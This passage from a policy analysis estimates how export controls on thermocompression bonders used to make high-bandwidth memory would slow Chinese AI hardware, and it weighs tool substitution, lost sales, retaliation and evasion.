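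The calculation for a worldwide freeze starts with 650 TC bonders, the midpoint of the estimate for the three large HBM makers. At 380 placements an hour, the makers needed about 460 bonders to produce the HBM sold in 2026. Because they have 41% more than they needed, a freeze would do little in its first year. The calculation also assumes that owners can get 25% more output from each machine after three years and 40% more after five, in line with the savings Kulicke & Soffa demonstrated for the film process.

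The loss from new controls depends on how fast the industry would have grown and how much warning it gets. With eight months' notice, memory makers could add the 280 machines Hanmi can build in that time.

| Planned growth in HBM output | Loss after 3 years, no notice | Loss after 3 years, 8 months' notice | Loss after 5 years, no notice | Loss after 5 years, 8 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
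| 25% a year | 10% | 0% | 35% | 7% |
| 40% a year | 36% | 8% | 63% | 47% |

Even if a freeze came without notice, the frozen fleet could make 1.8 times as much HBM in 2029 as in 2026, and twice as much in 2031. AI hardware would therefore keep growing, but more slowly.

Memory makers could also store more in each die. If a new generation of DRAM held a third more per die, the same number of placements would give a third more memory, which might erase the whole three-year loss at 25% growth. The freeze would cause a larger loss than estimated if many of the 650 machines were too old for HBM4, or if taller stacks with finer contacts slowed the machines down.

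None of this works unless South Korea also limits domestic sales and Chinese toolmakers stop expanding. The current proposals don't attempt this. McGuire's recommendations and the MATCH Act are meant to slow China, and both would leave SK hynix, Samsung and Micron free to buy as many bonders as they like for their factories outside China.

### From fewer chips to slower AI

A control on bonders reduces the number of new accelerators. It doesn't switch off the ones already in data centres, so total computing power falls behind by a smaller percentage than production does. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and plans to add 60, 90 and 135 units over the next three years. If a freeze removes none of the first year's additions, 15% of the second's and 36% of the third's, the total at the end is

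$$100 + 60 + 0.85 \times 90 + 0.64 \times 135 \approx 323$$

instead of 385. That is 16% less, although production in the third year is down by 36%. On the original plan, the world would have reached 323 units about five and a half months earlier. (The example ignores old chips that owners retire.)

Better algorithms also let developers do more with each chip. If they doubled the useful work per chip every year, three months of progress would make up for the missing 16%. AI would therefore keep improving under a freeze. But developers would have had those algorithms without the freeze too, so it would still set them back unless scarcity pushed them to find improvements they would otherwise have missed. Rhodium Group noted in December 2024 that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had stayed close to Western rivals that had far more chips. Testing new algorithms also takes computing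 power, though, so a long shortage could slow their development.

One to three years is a long wait at the current pace of AI hardware. When the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, NVIDIA's newest processors, Blackwell, used HBM3E. Two years later the company is selling the next generation, Rubin, with HBM4. McGuire, comparing published product plans, expected Huawei's best AI chip to fall from 20% of the processing power of NVIDIA's best in late 2025 to 4% by the end of 2027. That fivefold growth in the gap would matter more than the loss of a quarter of China's HBM. Restricting bonders now could do very little about the AI systems of 2027.

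Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of domestic chips by renting computing power abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the rule works, Chinese developers will depend more on accelerators made in China, and therefore on the bonders used to make them.

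### Do controls speed up Chinese replacement?

McGuire wants the United States and its allies to restrict far more equipment across all of China. His list includes every tool able to process 300 mm wafers, the size used for all advanced chips. Read literally, that would cover bonders that stack dies on such wafers. He also wants to suspend allied countries' exemptions until those countries match US rules.

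His best evidence shows what happens when only some suppliers take part. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms couldn't supply, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%. ASMPT could gain in the same way if South Korea alone stopped selling bonders.

The main objection is that controls push China to build its own tools and deprive allied firms of money for research. Rhodium Group states that US controls had accelerated China's efforts by late 2024. It reports that sales at the five largest Chinese makers of wafer-processing tools had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under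 a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

This growth doesn't show what would have happened without controls. CSIS points out that China set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking tools in 2015, three years before the United States began using controls widely. Research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and the tools for making them, industries where the United States imposed no controls.

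The market shares show a similar pattern. CSIS reports a Bernstein estimate of 15% for 2023. Together with Bernstein's other two figures, that implies a gain of at least 2.5 percentage points a year from 2021 to 2023 and a little over 3 from 2023 to 2026, which is at most a slight acceleration.

Fear of controls has changed what Chinese firms do. YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it, and the project occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. CSIS concludes that partial controls motivate China almost as much as strict ones but deny it much less technology. The same reasoning applies to bonders. CXMT already has good reason to expect a ban, so leaving Hanmi's machines uncontrolled probably does little to reassure it.

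Naura and its competitors now have to persuade CXMT to choose an unproven Chinese bonder over Hanmi's, and a ban would force CXMT to buy from them. This would probably speed up the replacement of foreign tools more for TC bonders than for lithography. McGuire's argument relies on the extreme complexity of wafer-processing tools, and a bonder for eight-high stacks is much simpler.

Restricting parts could slow the Chinese toolmakers. The June version of the MATCH Act treats their factories like advanced chip factories, so a German position sensor with a chip in it would need a licence. McGuire considers the current supply of Japanese and other allied parts a significant loophole. But small parts are easy to stockpile and hard to trace, so restrictions would probably delay the toolmakers by months rather than years.

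Sources also disagree about whether leaving service in place helps China. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that continued foreign servicing speeds up China's development of its own lithography tools. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in the Hindustan Times expects the opposite, because if ASML left, a Chinese competitor could hire its local staff and take its machines apart. The risk from dismantling seems small for bonders, since Chinese toolmakers have been able to buy TC bonders and take them apart for years and still have no proven replacement for HBM production.

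### Lost sales

ASML has the most to lose from the MATCH Act. *ASML Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, puts ASML's expected 2026 sales in China at about €9 billion, a fifth of its revenue. (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says up to $9 billion is at risk, which may be the same figure with the wrong currency.) But ASML expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned capacity, so it could probably sell some of the machines meant for China elsewhere.

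Past controls didn't reduce total sales either. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Part of that growth was stockpiling, which can't continue forever.

The sums for bonders are much smaller. Hanmi sold at most 173 billion won ($117 million) worth of HBM bonders to China in the first nine months of 2025. If Hanmi is right that demand will exceed supply from 2027, other customers would buy those machines. Lost revenue is therefore a weak argument against a ban on TC bonders, at least while the AI boom lasts. If demand for HBM collapsed, toolmakers would need Chinese customers much more.

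### Retaliation and evasion

China can retaliate long before a control on bonders has any effect. Less than 24 hours after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the chip and defence industries need. Within a week it opened an investigation into NVIDIA that could lead to a fine of up to half a year's revenue. Rhodium Group doubted that Beijing would go that far while Chinese firms depended on NVIDIA's chips. That reason for restraint is weaker now because NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland.

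The countries that make bonders are more exposed than the United States in some ways. ASMPT depends heavily on Chinese customers, and Samsung and SK hynix both run large memory factories in China. The MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned factories, but Beijing could still inspect or fine them, or favour their Chinese competitors. South Korea would have to accept these risks immediately in return for a reduction in Chinese HBM that might come in 2029.

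Singapore and the Netherlands face a similar choice, and the Dutch government has already protested the MATCH Act. A joint announcement by several governments would make it harder for China to single out one of them, but it would take longer to negotiate, which would leave more time for stockpiling.

Chinese companies have also become good at getting around lists of restricted companies. McGuire names subsidiaries of SMIC, Huawei and YMTC that are missing from the Entity List, and others that are listed with looser conditions than their parents. One of these subsidiaries, XMC, is developing HBM. He argues that a ban covering all of China is easier to enforce because officials don't have to work out who owns each factory.

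That would help with bonders, but a small amount of smuggling or resale could still defeat the policy. In the middle case for new TC bonders, China is 45 machines short at the end of 2029. Those machines would cost about $90 million at legal prices, and SK hynix was expected to order twice as many in a single month.
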